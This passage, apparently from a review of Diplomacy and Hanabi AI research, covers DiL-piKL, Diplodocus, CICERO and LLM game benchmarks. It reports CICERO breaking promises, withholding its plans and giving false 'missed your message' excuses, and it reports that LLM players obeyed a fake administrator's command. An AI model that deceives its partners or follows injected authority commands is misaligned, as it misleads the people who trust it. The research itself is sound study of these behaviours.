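5. Train the value network on the values from step 3 and the policy network on the policies, and repeat.

The anchor stays fixed throughout Diplodocus's training, so the penalty always measures the agent's distance from the same human games. DeepSeek, by contrast, changed the anchor while training R1-Zero.

When DiL-piKL was used only during play, with networks trained purely on human games, it did little better than search without a penalty. The large gain came when the networks had also been trained through self-play with DiL-piKL. Self-play gives the value network many positions that arise between strong but human-like players. The network also learns what a position is worth when both sides defend it accurately, which it could not learn well from imitation bots that blunder.

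### What the no-regret proof covers

Bakhtin and colleagues prove that DiL-piKL is a no-regret algorithm. A player's total shortfall, or *regret*, over T rounds grows no faster than roughly log T / λ, whatever the other players do. The proof includes the penalty in the scores, so a player with no regret balances winning and staying close to the anchor well.

The result is stronger in a two-player zero-sum game, where the players' current policies, as well as their average policies, converge to the unique equilibrium of the game with the penalty included. The penalty damps the cycles that ordinary self-play can produce.

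The guarantee is much weaker with seven players. Their joint play approaches a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, in which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed way of playing. A game may have many of these equilibria, and the theorem does not identify which one the players will reach. It also covers only a single turn with fixed values and a fixed list of actions, but training keeps changing both.

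The mathematics also doesn't guarantee human-like play. Jacob and colleagues prove that the policy's KL divergence from the anchor ends up no larger than D/λ, where D is the largest possible reward. With D = 1 and λ = 0.1, the limit is 10, which would still allow an agent to always make a move that people make only once in 22,000 times. The evidence that these agents stay close to people comes from tests on human games.

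### The Diplodocus tournament

Bakhtin and colleagues then organised 200 games, each with one bot and six people. The 62 participants ranged from beginners to experts and knew that every game included a bot, but all the players were anonymous. The organisers paid people by the hour to give them less reason to collude. Four bots played 50 games each: DORA, BRBot (a best response to pure imitation), and two versions of Diplodocus.

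The table ranks the players who played at least five games. Elo ratings account for the strength of the opponents and the power each player was given, since France, for example, is easier to play than England. The margins are one standard error.

| Rank | Player | Elo | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Diplodocus-High | 181 | 27% ± 4 | 50 |
| 2 | Person | 162 | 25% ± 6 | 13 |
| 3 | Diplodocus-Low | 152 | 26% ± 4 | 50 |
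| 4 | Person | 138 | 22% ± 9 | 7 |
| 5 | Person | 136 | 22% ± 3 | 57 |
| 6 | BRBot | 119 | 23% ± 4 | 50 |
| 32 | DORA | −20 | 13% ± 3 | 50 |

Both versions of Diplodocus scored nearly twice an equal share. Two people averaged more, but one (35 per cent) had played only two games and the other (29 per cent) only one. The results support the researchers' conclusion that Diplodocus played at least at the level of the experts in this group, but the margins of error are too wide to show that it was better than the best people, or even clearly better than BRBot. A contractor ended many of the first 80 or so games earlier than planned, though this affected people and bots alike.

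DORA came 32nd out of 43. Its average score was close to an equal share, so an agent without any human data could compete among players of mixed ability. But it was far behind agents that had used human games.

Three expert players reviewed seven games by each bot without knowing which bot was which. One noticed that DORA, playing Turkey, repeatedly seemed to expect Russia not to attack, and that it didn't account for vindictiveness. Another wrote that DORA attacked too many neighbours at once without considering that they would turn against it. The stingy proposer in the ultimatum game similarly fails to anticipate retaliation.

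BRBot had a different fault. According to one expert, it signalled cooperation to every player, which is no better than signalling it to none. It sometimes even issued orders that invited other players to take its own supply centres. An agent trained against copies of itself could plausibly learn such habits, because the copies do not start to play more warily in response.

All three experts chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest bot, the most human-like and the one they would most like as an ally, but they disagreed about which version. One called Diplodocus-Low "exceptional" and found Diplodocus-High "practical" and "boring". Another called Diplodocus-Low "very weak".

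### Strong, weak and no regularisation

High and Low refer to the values of λ during training. Diplodocus-High trained with 0.01 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-Low with 0.0001 and 0.1. The researchers also compared them with agents trained without a penalty, in games among a varied group of bots. Scores in these games have a standard error of about one percentage point. Every agent below used the same network design.

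| Agent | Starting networks | Human influence during self-play | Score among bots | Score with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Human games | Penalty, λ of 0.01 or 0.1 | 28% | 27% |
| Diplodocus-Low | Human games | Penalty, λ of 0.0001 or 0.1 | 29% | 26% |
| DNVI-NPU | Human games | Imitation network proposes the moves | 20% | Not tested |
| BRBot | Human games | The other six players imitate people | 18% | 23% |
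| DNVI | Human games | None | 15% | Not tested |
| DORA | Random | None | 13% | 13% |

The scores of DNVI and DORA show that starting from human play added only two points when nothing preserved it. Restricting the agent to moves that an imitation network proposed added five more, and the KL penalty did much better than either. During training, DNVI and DORA became worse at predicting the moves in about 630 held-out human games, while Diplodocus-High became much stronger and its predictions stayed accurate.

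Diplodocus-Low scored about the same as Diplodocus-High, even though it sometimes trained with almost no penalty. But both versions drew λ = 0.1 half the time, so even Diplodocus-Low regularly met players who stayed close to human habits. The comparison therefore does not show what would happen if every player in training had a very small λ.

The scores among bots probably overstate Diplodocus's strength, because five of the eight bots in the group used DiL-piKL or a close relative of it and so behaved much like Diplodocus's model of other players. The games with people are a fairer test, but they did not include DNVI or DNVI-NPU. The evidence that a lasting penalty works better than a human start alone therefore comes from games between programs.

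### One community's habits

The anchor needs a great deal of human play to train on. Bakhtin and colleagues used roughly 46,000 games from a single website, webDiplomacy.net. Meta's full collection from the site, described in the CICERO paper, has 125,261 games. Few activities leave records on that scale. The self-driving study used only 30 minutes of data, but its cars needed to learn a general style of driving, whereas a Diplomacy player has to know what people do in a vast number of different positions.

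The researchers also trained the anchor only on moves by the top-rated half of the site's players. This makes the anchor a better guide to good play, but it may predict beginners' moves less well. The researchers recruited the tournament's players from the same website and from Diplomacy mailing lists, so Diplodocus played against people whose habits its data probably covered. A group of friends who had taught themselves the game might open differently or use support orders to signal something else, and the penalty would then hold the agent to the wrong conventions.

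A strong anchor can also keep an agent from choosing good moves that people rarely make. With λ = 0.1, a move that people make once in 10,000 times has to be worth about 0.92 more than one they almost always make for the agent to be equally likely to choose either, and an outright win is worth only 1. Diplodocus mostly avoids this problem by choosing its own moves with a tiny λ, though it can still choose only among the moves its policy network proposes.

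Anonymity made the tournament easier because the other six players could not identify the bot and gang up on it. But it also made play harder because players could not use what they had learned about each other's styles and reputations in earlier games, which ordinarily helps them decide whom to trust. One expert said that Diplodocus-High kept proposing the same alliance after the other player had declined it. People who met the bot repeatedly and recognized it could learn to exploit that habit, and the bot would not learn from them because its anchor is fixed.

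## CICERO: negotiating with people in natural language

Diplodocus stayed close enough to human habits to compete with experts, but it played without exchanging messages. In the full game of Diplomacy, players negotiate privately before every set of orders. Meta's Diplomacy team built CICERO for this version in 2022. Bakhtin and colleagues report that CICERO sent and received an average of 292 messages per game, in English. Many of these contained exact plans, so an unclear message could ruin a joint attack or lead an ally to side with another player.

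CICERO has a planner that chooses moves and a language model that writes messages. The two are connected by an *intent*, a set of planned orders for CICERO and for the person it is writing to.

### From conversation to plan

At each point in a turn, CICERO first predicts what everyone will do. A network trained on human games takes the board, the recent orders and CICERO's own conversations as input, and estimates how likely each player is to give each set of orders. piKL uses these estimates as its anchor policy, so a message can change CICERO's plan by changing the anchor.

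If CICERO relied on imitation alone, it would be easy to deceive. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) describes a position in which the imitation network, playing England, gave a 94 per cent probability to sending an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium. England had not agreed to this, but the network now gave Belgium 85 per cent. In human games, such thanks tend to follow a real agreement, so the network had learned to predict the move after the thanks.

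piKL corrects this by also considering what each move is worth to the player who makes it. CICERO does not try to detect lies during play. It simply expects a player to break a promise when breaking it would pay well enough.

In one example, CICERO plays France and has offered to end a fight with England. If England accepts, CICERO predicts that England will withdraw 85 per cent of the time, so it pulls back its own fleet and starts to move its armies away from the coast. If England replies that it cannot trust France, CICERO predicts an attack about 90 per cent of the time, so it sends its fleet to attack Edinburgh and keeps its armies on the coast to defend. If England agrees only if the French armies leave Kiel and Holland, CICERO withdraws the fleet but keeps the armies where they are, because moving them would leave it too vulnerable.

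Private conversations complicate the planning. If Italy and Austria have secretly discussed a move to Venice, France's plans should not take it into account. CICERO therefore runs piKL separately for each pair made up of itself and one of the other six players, using only the conversation the two share. It then combines the six predictions into 1,000 possible sets of orders, gives more weight to sets in which the players' orders fit together, and looks for its best reply.

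### Why CICERO holds itself to human habits less tightly

For its own move, CICERO picks the action a with the highest value of

u(a) + λ · log τ(a)

where u(a) is the expected score and τ(a) is the probability that a person in its position, having had the same conversations, would choose a. Here λ is 0.003. When CICERO predicts the other players, it draws λ from six values between 0.001 and 0.3, and raises them when the position is hard to evaluate.

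Suppose people almost always make one move and make another only once in 1,000 times. With λ at 0.003, CICERO chooses the rare move if it is worth at least 0.02 more than the common one, on a scale where an outright win is worth 1. With λ at 0.3, the rare move would need to be worth about 2.1 more, which is impossible, so CICERO expects a player of that type to make the common move.

CICERO needs different settings for predicting other players' moves and choosing its own because a prediction has to include people's habits and mistakes, but CICERO gains nothing by copying a mistake. The small penalty still matters when several moves have nearly the same value, because CICERO then chooses the one that best fits what it has said.

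### From plan to message

The intent for a message includes CICERO's currently planned move and orders for the recipient. CICERO selects the recipient's orders from those the recipient is likely to give or would benefit from, choosing the ones that are best for CICERO. This lets it propose a better plan than the one the recipient had in mind.

The 2.7-billion-parameter language model takes the intent, the conversation, the board and recent orders as input. Given the same board but different intents, it generates different messages. If England's intent is to take Belgium with French help, the message to France is "Mind supporting Edi - Bel?" If the intent is to let France have Belgium, the message offers support instead.

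Several filters then check each draft. Sixteen classifiers detect nonsense. They were trained to tell human messages from corrupted copies, for example with Paris changed to Picardy, and they rejected 53 per cent of the drafts in the league games. Another filter rejects messages that make CICERO's planned move seem less likely. A third estimates how the recipient would respond to each draft and removes drafts that would hurt CICERO, for example by revealing an attack. The researchers also blocked about 100 words and phrases, including "timezone" and "previous game", because the model tended to invent facts about its personal life and earlier games.

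CICERO updates its plan whenever it sends or receives a message, and plays the latest version when the turn ends. It decides whether to message someone partly by imitating people. But the top 5 per cent of players sent almost two and a half times as many messages per turn as the average, so the researchers added rules that made CICERO start more conversations.

### How the human messages got their labels

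The human data came from 125,261 games recorded on webDiplomacy.net. Of these, 40,408 included conversation, with 12,901,662 messages in total. To teach the model to write from a plan, the researchers needed the plan behind each message, which the records do not contain.

The researchers trained a second network to infer orders from conversation, and used the inferred orders as labels. They did not use the orders that players eventually gave, because a sender may have been lying or may have changed plans after a later message.

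To reduce the effect of lies, the researchers removed the 5 per cent of turns that seemed most likely to provoke a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn". To exclude later changes of plan, they showed the network each conversation only up to the message it was labelling. They also added invented messages in which both players said "I've entered those orders", so that the network would treat the latest proposal as agreed. On 194 messages they had labelled by hand, the network's answers contained the right orders 97 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for a basic version.

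The language model then learned to predict each human message from its label, the conversation and the board. During play, the planner supplies the intent in place of the label.

Two expert players on the team rated unfiltered messages in 126 situations without knowing which version of the model wrote them. "High quality" means notably good compared with what an average person would write.

| What the model reads | Fits the board | Fits the plan | High quality | Perplexity |
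|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 61.9% | 76.2% | 20.6% | 8.02 |
| Conversation and board | 84.1% | 83.3% | 29.4% | 7.94 |
| Conversation, board and intent (CICERO) | 87.3% | 92.9% | 37.3% | 7.70 |

Intents made the messages more consistent with the plan and the model better at predicting what people write. About one message in eight was still inconsistent with the state of the board, which is why CICERO needed so many filters.

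### Self-play over moves only

The planner has to estimate what a position is worth. Roughly 100,000 final scores from human games were too few and too noisy to teach it to do this well, so the researchers used self-play. In these games, the copies of CICERO gave orders but sent no messages, because simulating the conversations would have taken a very large amount of computation.

Leaving out the talk creates a problem, because people's orders match partly as a result of talking. Suppose France attacks Ruhr half the time and Munich half the time, and Germany has always arranged to support the right attack. If each player had a separate anchor policy, the four combinations of attack and support would each have a probability of one quarter, and the support would be wasted half the time. CICERO's self-play instead used a joint anchor, which gives each of the two matching combinations a probability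 of one half. For a full set of orders a from all seven players, the target policy is

p(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp( Σᵢ Qᵢ(aᵢ) / λ )

where τ(a) is the probability that people would give that whole set, and Qᵢ is the expected value to player i of that player's part of it. The anchor stayed fixed, and λ was 0.03. The copies could therefore learn what coordinated play is worth without holding the conversations that produce it.

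Brown and colleagues compared this with self-play that used separate anchors. Against six imitation agents that coordinated their moves, the joint version scored 55 per cent and the separate version 47 per cent. Against agents that chose their moves independently, the joint version did worse, scoring 22 per cent to the separate version's 26. The joint method helps only if the other players coordinate, as people do in games where they can talk.

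CICERO's language model learned to write from human messages, and it was never trained with a reward for winning. Its copies exchanged no messages during self-play, so they could not develop a code. This rules out the kind of drift seen in the Facebook bots, where reward acted directly on the words. Reward could change which moves CICERO discussed, but it could not change what "Bulgaria" meant, because the game's rules fix the meaning of an order and the model learned how to describe orders from human messages.

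Reward influences the wording indirectly when CICERO discards messages that would hurt its position. But those messages come from a model trained on human writing, and CICERO predicts the response to each one from how people reacted in recorded games. This resembles the picture game of Lazaridou and colleagues, where a frozen caption model produced messages that people understood well.

The separation also means that CICERO cannot learn from winning which tone calms an angry neighbour, or when a question works better than a proposal. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that CICERO considers conversation only in terms of the current turn's moves and does not model how a message might affect a relationship later in the game. Its intents also give it little control over asking questions, explaining its actions or revealing information strategically. The team considered intents that specify tone,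 but these were harder to label in human messages and harder for the planner to choose.

Imitation can also preserve unwanted habits. Of the pronouns the researchers counted in the human messages, 75 per cent were masculine and 1 per cent were feminine. CICERO in turn overused "he" and "him" for other players.

### Forty games in a human league

CICERO played 40 games in an online league between 19 August and 13 October 2022. Each negotiation lasted five minutes, and the games ended after the in-game year 1908. CICERO sent 5,277 messages and faced 82 different people.

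CICERO's average score was 25.8 per cent, about 1.8 times an equal share of 14.3 per cent. Its six opponents averaged 12.4 per cent, which follows from CICERO's score because the scores in each game add up to 100 per cent. CICERO ranked in the top 10 per cent of participants who had played more than one game. Among the 19 who had played at least five, it came second to a player who averaged 35 per cent over 11 games. CICERO also won an eight-game tournament within the league.

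Some of CICERO's messages in these games misdescribed the board, contradicted its plans or were bad strategy. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that time pressure helped hide these mistakes, since people in a hurry make similar ones, and they suggest that slower games with longer negotiations would be harder for CICERO.

### How much the talking helped

An agent could score well in this league through better tactics alone. To see whether conversation improved CICERO's teamwork, the researchers counted the support orders between CICERO and other players that matched a move the supported player made. They also calculated what CICERO would have ordered before any talk that turn, and what Diplodocus-High, which ignores messages, would have ordered in the same positions.

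| Source of the orders | Matching support orders per game |
|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1.6 |
| CICERO, before the turn's talk | 2.1 |
| CICERO, after the turn's talk | 2.6 |
| People in the same games | 3.5 |

Talking raised CICERO's count by a quarter, but people coordinated with one another considerably more.

Tests against simulated people were less reliable. Against six agents that imitated human players, CICERO scored 32.0 per cent, and a version that sent no messages scored 13.7 per cent. But a version without intents or filters scored 35.5 per cent, and one that sent about four times as many messages scored 50.4 per cent. The imitation agents had learned that people who exchange many friendly messages usually cooperate, so any bot could gain their cooperation by writing a lot. Sending more messages made almost no difference against six copies of CICERO. Simulated partners could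 therefore make a talkative bot look skilful, much as the agreeable partner in the Facebook experiments rewarded stubbornness.

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, argue that CICERO wins mainly through strategy. They first ran 180 games among seven copies of CICERO, three of which could send messages. Some sent normal messages, some sent only messages about moves, and some sent random messages from old games. The best type of message gained only 0.2 more supply centres than random messages, with a margin of error that included zero, while playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8.

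Those games involved no people, so the researchers then organised 24 games in which two to four people played against several copies of CICERO. A copy of CICERO won 20 of them, but CICERO held 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games if all the players had been equally good. The supply centre counts are better evidence of its tactical skill. CICERO finished with an average of 7.9 centres when it played Austria, while people averaged 1.0. The averages for Italy, which needs careful coordination between fleets and armies, were 4.1 for CICERO and 3.9 for people.

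To measure persuasion, Wongkamjan and colleagues asked players to enter their planned orders before each negotiation. An attempt counted as successful if the other player adopted a suggested move that was not in their original plan. People persuaded other people in 21.1 per cent of attempts, but persuaded CICERO in only 8.6 per cent. CICERO persuaded people in 10.9 per cent of its attempts.

Tactics therefore probably account for most of CICERO's advantage. Conversation still helped it coordinate, and it had to talk well enough for people to cooperate with it. Its planner also depended on human data, so its tactical strength did not come from self-play alone.

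### Promises, silence and excuses

Bakhtin and colleagues write that they controlled CICERO's dialogue to make it "largely honest and helpful". Park and colleagues dispute this description in *AI Deception*. The accuracy of the description depends partly on whether honesty covers only what CICERO says about its next move.

CICERO writes each message from the move it plans at that moment, so it seldom announces a move it does not intend to make. But it revises the plan after every message, and the small λ lets it abandon an announced move for a slightly better one. It can therefore break a promise later in the turn that matched its plan when sent, which leaves an ally who relied on the promise in the same position as if CICERO had lied.

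CICERO could also mislead people by saying nothing. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop CICERO, on how this happened. When CICERO planned to attack someone, the language model produced messages that were honest about the attack, and the filter rejected all of them because they would have revealed the plan. CICERO then stopped writing to that player.

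On the next turn, CICERO would often apologise and claim that it had not seen the player's message in time and would otherwise have changed its orders. Zijlstra presumes that it learned this from people, who often say something similar after a silence. The excuse worked surprisingly well, as long as CICERO did not use it repeatedly on the same player. Tying messages to intents could not prevent this false excuse, because an intent describes only moves.

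Wongkamjan and colleagues used software to find messages in which a player committed to a move and then did something else. CICERO broke commitments in 0.76 per cent of its messages to people, compared with 1.5 per cent of people's messages to one another. About half of the cases the software flagged were errors, and it could not detect broken alliances or silence. Still, the figures give some support to Meta's claim if honesty means doing what one said one would do.

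CICERO kept its word more often than people did, but players thought that 14.4 per cent of its messages were lies, compared with 7.1 per cent of other people's. Their suspicions were unreliable, since they correctly identified only five lies among 2,276 messages from other people. Even so, CICERO had not fully learned how people build trust, because it seemed less trustworthy than they did.

### Playing people who did not know

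The league players did not know that they were playing against an AI. The website told its users that it took part in AI research and that some types of game might include AI agents, but nobody told the players about CICERO before their games. Brown and colleagues say this was because they wanted to see whether CICERO could pass as a person and expected players to treat a known bot differently. In earlier games without talk, some players had tried to identify the bot so they could attack it. After the experiment, the team told all the participants about CICERO and asked for permission to publish their conversations.

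This answers the objection about fairness to CICERO better than the one about fairness to the players. People who had confided in an ally, or forgiven one for a missed message, learned only afterwards that the ally was a program. Asking for their consent then could not give them the choice of avoiding it. The researchers warn that similar methods could be used to manipulate people, such as by defrauding them, and call for more research on safeguards before anyone deploys such methods.

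Secrecy also limits what the league results show. During the 40 games, no player's message suggested they thought CICERO was a bot, although one player voiced a suspicion afterwards. Wongkamjan and colleagues told their players in advance that a bot was present and asked them to guess which opponents it controlled. The average F-score of these guesses, which reflects both missed bots and false alarms, rose from 0.58 to 0.81 by the end. Calling every opponent a bot would have scored about the same as the final guesses, because CICERO held most of the seats, but people who had met CICERO before were better at spotting it.

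People also behaved differently towards a partner they suspected of being a machine. They marked 273 of their messages to CICERO (about 5 per cent) as deliberate lies, compared with 45 of their messages to other people (about 2 per cent). The researchers think players expected CICERO not to hold grudges. CICERO's training data covered only how people treat one another, which may be a poor guide to how they treat a known bot.

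### Language models without Diplomacy training

CICERO needed millions of Diplomacy messages for training, but *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) showed that general-purpose language models can play the full game without special training. The software describes the board in text, lists the legal orders and lets the models exchange messages before each move. Each model keeps a private diary and a record that labels other players as friends or enemies.

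In the main test, each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a model with 24 billion parameters. The score combined years survived and centres held, with a bonus for an early win. OpenAI's o3 had the highest average, at 41.2, and gemma-3-12b had the lowest, at 29.4. The game rejected between 6 and 14 per cent of the models' orders as invalid. Some of the models' weak play came from their instructions. When the researchers told Devstral-Small to attack more and gave it examples, it won nine games out of ten instead of three.

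The researchers used another language model to find promises in the models' messages and check whether the next orders kept them. Four models broke between 35 and 51 per cent of their promises on average, and were most likely to break promises of military support. These rates are not comparable with CICERO's 0.76 per cent, which is a share of all messages, including the many that contained no promise. However, CICERO's intents tie its messages to its orders, and nothing in this set-up does the same.

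Another result shows why games among language models may be a poor test of skill with people. A model playing Turkey had to win over six hostile neighbours, all played by Mistral-Small. Appeals to reason, empathy or fairness had little success. A fake administrator's command telling the recipient to obey worked in 31 per cent of attempts, but a person would be unlikely to fall for it.

Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, compared the negotiating style of language models with that of people. They took 1,000 negotiations from webDiplomacy and had three models write a reply in each. Another model checked the replies for eight tactics, such as discussing moves, building rapport and apologising. All three models differed from people, especially one trained on examples of mathematical and programming reasoning. The models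 offered less reassurance and fewer personal thoughts than people did.

The researchers then trained the models on 18,420 messages by people who went on to gain territory. This brought the models' mix of tactics closer to that of people, particularly in rapport, compliments and apologies, but reassurance and personal thoughts remained difficult. In the human games, all eight tactics correlated modestly with gains in territory, though players in strong positions may find it easier to negotiate. Li and colleagues did not have the trained models play full games, so a more human style may not have made them better negotiators.

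*DipLLM* (2025) also trains a language model for Diplomacy, but for the version without messages. None of these three studies tested its agents in games with people. Duffy and colleagues list human opponents as future work. Their models date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have appeared since, so the scores are a poor guide to how well current models play. A useful test would put a current model in games with people who had agreed to play against an AI, and record whether they kept cooperating with it after it first broke a promise.

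## How much human data helps: comparisons in Hanabi

CICERO combined human games, planning and self-play, so we can't tell from its league results how much the human games contributed. The comparison is cleaner in Hanabi, where agents that used either no human games, fewer than 2,000, or about 100,000 have all played with the same partners under the same scoring rule. Off-belief learning, which uses no human games, beat every agent that had only the small set and came within 1.6 points of one that had the large set. But the partners were models of people, and trials with real people have not compared the same agents.

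### How a best response to a clone goes wrong

In Overcooked, people did better with an agent trained as a best response to a clone of human players than with one trained by self-play. If the clone were a perfect model of a person, no other training method could do better. Hu and colleagues explained in 2022 why a flawed clone causes problems.

As in chess, a clone that does not look ahead struggles to match strong players, so an agent that trains only with the clone never learns what a strong partner can do.

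The clone also has no examples to copy when the agent gives a hint that no person would give in that position, so its reply is arbitrary. If the clone happens to play a useful card, the agent gains a point and gives the same hint more often, until the hint becomes a private signal. The Facebook bots exploited a frozen partner's readiness to agree in much the same way. A person who receives the odd hint has no reason to respond as the clone did. Hu and colleagues warn that people may then abandon their usual habits, or even quit because their partner seems to make no sense.

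Two copies of Hu and colleagues' clone averaged 19.7 points together, but an agent trained as a best response to the clone averaged 23.2 when paired with it. They took such a high score with a weak partner as a sign that the agent had adapted to the clone's flaws.

### Three steps that keep the agent close to people

Hu and colleagues trained the clone on roughly 240,000 two-player games from the website BoardGameArena, without selecting for skill. The average score in those games was 15.9. The clone scored higher because it always played the move to which it assigned the highest probability. In games it had not been trained on, it chose the same move as the human player 64 per cent of the time.

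Their own agent, piKL3, weighs the expected number of points still to come against human habit, using the same rule by which CICERO chose its own moves. The values of λ are much larger than in Diplomacy because a Hanabi game is worth up to 25 points, whereas a Diplomacy win is worth 1. The method has three steps:

1. **Build a better model of people.** A search program plays 250,000 games with itself, using the clone as its anchor and a λ of around 1, 2, 5 or 10 for each player. A new network then learns to imitate these games.
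2. **Train a best response to the new model.** The anchor is still the clone, but λ is only 0.1.
3. **Search during play.** Before each move, the agent simulates 5,000 continuations. The anchor is now the policy from step 2, and λ is 2.

Using several values of λ in step 1 produces partners of different strengths. Two copies of the new model averaged 21.8 points when set to play as if λ were 10, and 22.7 as if it were 1. Even the strongest penalty produced a better player than the clone, probably because a team that loses its last life loses all its points. Avoiding a loss of 15 or 20 points can outweigh the penalty for a move that people seldom make.

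In step 2, the penalty discourages private signals. If people make one move 1,000 times as often as another, the agent will choose the rarer move only if it is worth about 0.7 points more. An odd hint no longer becomes established just because a lucky reply from the partner adds a tenth of a point.

Step 3 deals with positions that the agent did not meet in training, where a neural network's choice can be arbitrarily bad. With λ at 2, a move that the trained policy makes a hundred times less likely than another must be worth 9.2 points more to make up the difference. The search therefore overrules the policy mostly when its move would be disastrous, which a few simulated moves are enough to show.

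### Two trials with people

Hu and colleagues recruited 56 testers through Reddit, Twitter, Facebook, Discord and BoardGameArena. Each played one game with piKL3, one with the plain best response to the clone, and one with a human expert who had played Hanabi for more than 500 hours. Everyone had a random username, and the agents waited longer before uncertain moves so that their timing would not reveal that they were agents. The testers rated their own skill. The table gives average scores and standard errors.

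| Testers | With a human expert | With the plain best response | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (56) | 14.5 ± 1.5 | 16.7 ± 1.3 | 17.2 ± 1.3 |
| Newcomers (2) | 0 | 0 | 10.0 ± 7.1 |
| Beginners (17) | 9.1 ± 2.7 | 14.8 ± 2.4 | 14.5 ± 2.6 |
| Intermediate (23) | 14.6 ± 2.3 | 19.5 ± 1.6 | 18.5 ± 1.8 |
| Experts (14) | 23.1 ± 0.6 | 16.9 ± 2.4 | 19.3 ± 2.1 |

Both agents scored higher overall than the human experts, but with only one game per pairing, the margins of error are wide. The half-point difference between the agents is little evidence that one is better than the other. Even the 2.6-point gap between piKL3 and the experts is only about 1.4 standard errors, assuming the games are independent.

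The results are much clearer for the experts themselves, who averaged 23.1 points with expert testers and 9.1 with beginners. Beginners make more mistakes, but these beginners averaged over 14 with each agent, so their mistakes probably do not explain the whole drop. Hu and colleagues point out that the expert community has settled on a few well-known sets of conventions, which its members discuss on forums and Discord. Many advanced players also play mostly with people they know and review their games together. A beginner who does not know these conventions may miss the signal in an expert's hint, or give a hint that the expert reads too much into.

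The human experts played almost perfectly within their own community but badly outside it, much as self-play agents do well with copies of themselves and badly with strangers. Being human and very good at the game was therefore not enough to play well with people in general. The two agents had learned from BoardGameArena's much broader mix of players, which may be why they did better than the experts when paired with beginners and intermediate players, but worse when paired with experts.

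In the second trial, Hu and colleagues had experts alternate between the two agents for up to 20 games. The experts knew which agent they were playing with and earned 60 cents a point.

| Agent | Games | Average score | Perfect scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain best response | 111 | 21.2 ± 0.6 | 22.5% |
| piKL3 | 113 | 22.2 ± 0.5 | 31.9% |

The p-values were 0.097 for the average score and 0.058 for the share of perfect games, so the evidence favours piKL3 but is not conclusive. Points are harder to gain near the maximum score. According to Hu and colleagues, improving a policy from 20 to 21 points takes about as much training as reaching 20 from scratch. They did not have the resources to test the three steps separately, so it is unclear which of them helped.

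Experts scored higher with both agents in this trial than in the first. The pay may have helped, but repeated games also gave them time to learn each agent's habits.

Neither trial included an agent trained without human games. Hu and colleagues note that published agents trained that way averaged about 16 points with a similar clone, while their own two agents averaged about 23 with their clone. This comparison probably exaggerates the value of human data, because the plain best response had trained with that same clone and piKL3 with an improved version of it.

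### A shared test with human proxies

Few research groups can arrange trials like these. In 2025, Dizdarević and colleagues created the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge, which replaces people with human proxies. They collected 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live, whose players follow the H-Group conventions, and trained clones on these games.

They then improved the clones through self-play with a penalty. If τ is the clone and π the proxy, training minimises

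(1 − w) · (self-play loss) + w · KL(τ ‖ π)

The self-play loss falls as the proxy learns to score more, and w was 0.2 or 0.3 for the two-player proxies. The penalty takes the two policies in the opposite order from piKL's. piKL uses KL(π ‖ τ), which is large when a policy makes moves that people rarely make, whereas the proxies' penalty uses KL(τ ‖ π), which is large when a policy stops making moves that people do make. Suppose again that 90 per cent of drivers swerve right and 10 per cent left. A policy that always swerves right has a divergence of 0.11 in piKL's version and an infinite divergence in this one. The penalty therefore strongly discourages the proxies from dropping the less common human moves.

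The two-player clones scored zero in 11 and 18 per cent of games with their own copies, while the proxies did so in 0.1 per cent or less. In three-player games, one clone averaged 18.9 points when it joined two proxies, but only 6.9 after self-play without the penalty (w set to zero). The unpenalised agent also played badly with its own copies, so the drop reflects lost skill as well as drift.

Dizdarević and colleagues keep the proxies on their own server and allow each registered entrant 1,000 games, so nobody can train an agent against them. They released only 3,079 human games, 1,858 of them two-player, to encourage methods that need little data. The table shows two-player scores with the proxies.

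| Agent | Human data used | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to a clone | Full set of about 100,000 games | 22.6 | 23 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | None | 21.0 | 22 |
| Best response to a clone | Released games | 19.4 | 20 |
| Fictitious co-play | None | 14.0 | 16 |
| Other-Play | None | 13.9 | 19 |
| Self-play with a penalty for leaving the clone | Released games | 12.8 | 15 |
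| Self-play | None | 10.2 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the conventions | General text and a description of the conventions | 9.9 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | General text | 5.4 | 0 |
| Clone | Released games | 2.1 | 0 |

The proxies themselves averaged 22.8 points together. The challenge team's blog post, AH2AC2, gives the same standings.

How an agent used the released games affected its score more than whether it had them. The clone trained on them usually lost all its lives. An agent trained by self-play with the clone as an anchor scored 12.8, and one trained with the clone as a practice partner scored 19.4. Using the full set of games, which is about 50 times larger, added another 3.2 points.

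The clone trained on the small set predicted 46 per cent of human moves in unseen games. The best response trained with that clone predicted only 25 per cent, yet it was the better partner. A good teammate has to understand what people's moves mean and make moves that people understand, but it does not have to choose the moves they would.

Off-belief learning did surprisingly well with no human data, but its 1.6-point lead over the best response with the small set may not come from the training method alone. Dizdarević and colleagues used off-belief agents that the method's inventors had already trained, with networks that keep a running memory of the game. The best response and Other-Play agents had simpler networks without memory. None of the entries combined off-belief learning with the released games, although the method's higher levels could in principle learn from a few observations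 which of several conventions a group uses.

Other-Play's median score was 19 but its mean was only 13.9, so it usually did fairly well but failed badly in a substantial minority of games. From the mean alone, readers couldn't tell whether it was an unreliable partner or a consistently mediocre one.

DeepSeek-R1, which had no special training for Hanabi, nearly doubled its two-player score when its instructions described the H-Group conventions. In three-player games it averaged 14.4 points without the description and 14.6 with it, slightly ahead of every agent trained on the released games. The three-player comparison did not include off-belief learning, and DeepSeek-R1 played only 100 games in each test. Much stronger language models have appeared since. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) compares language models' Hanabi scores with a large set of human game logs, but a model can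 score well without suiting a human partner.

### Do the proxies play like people?

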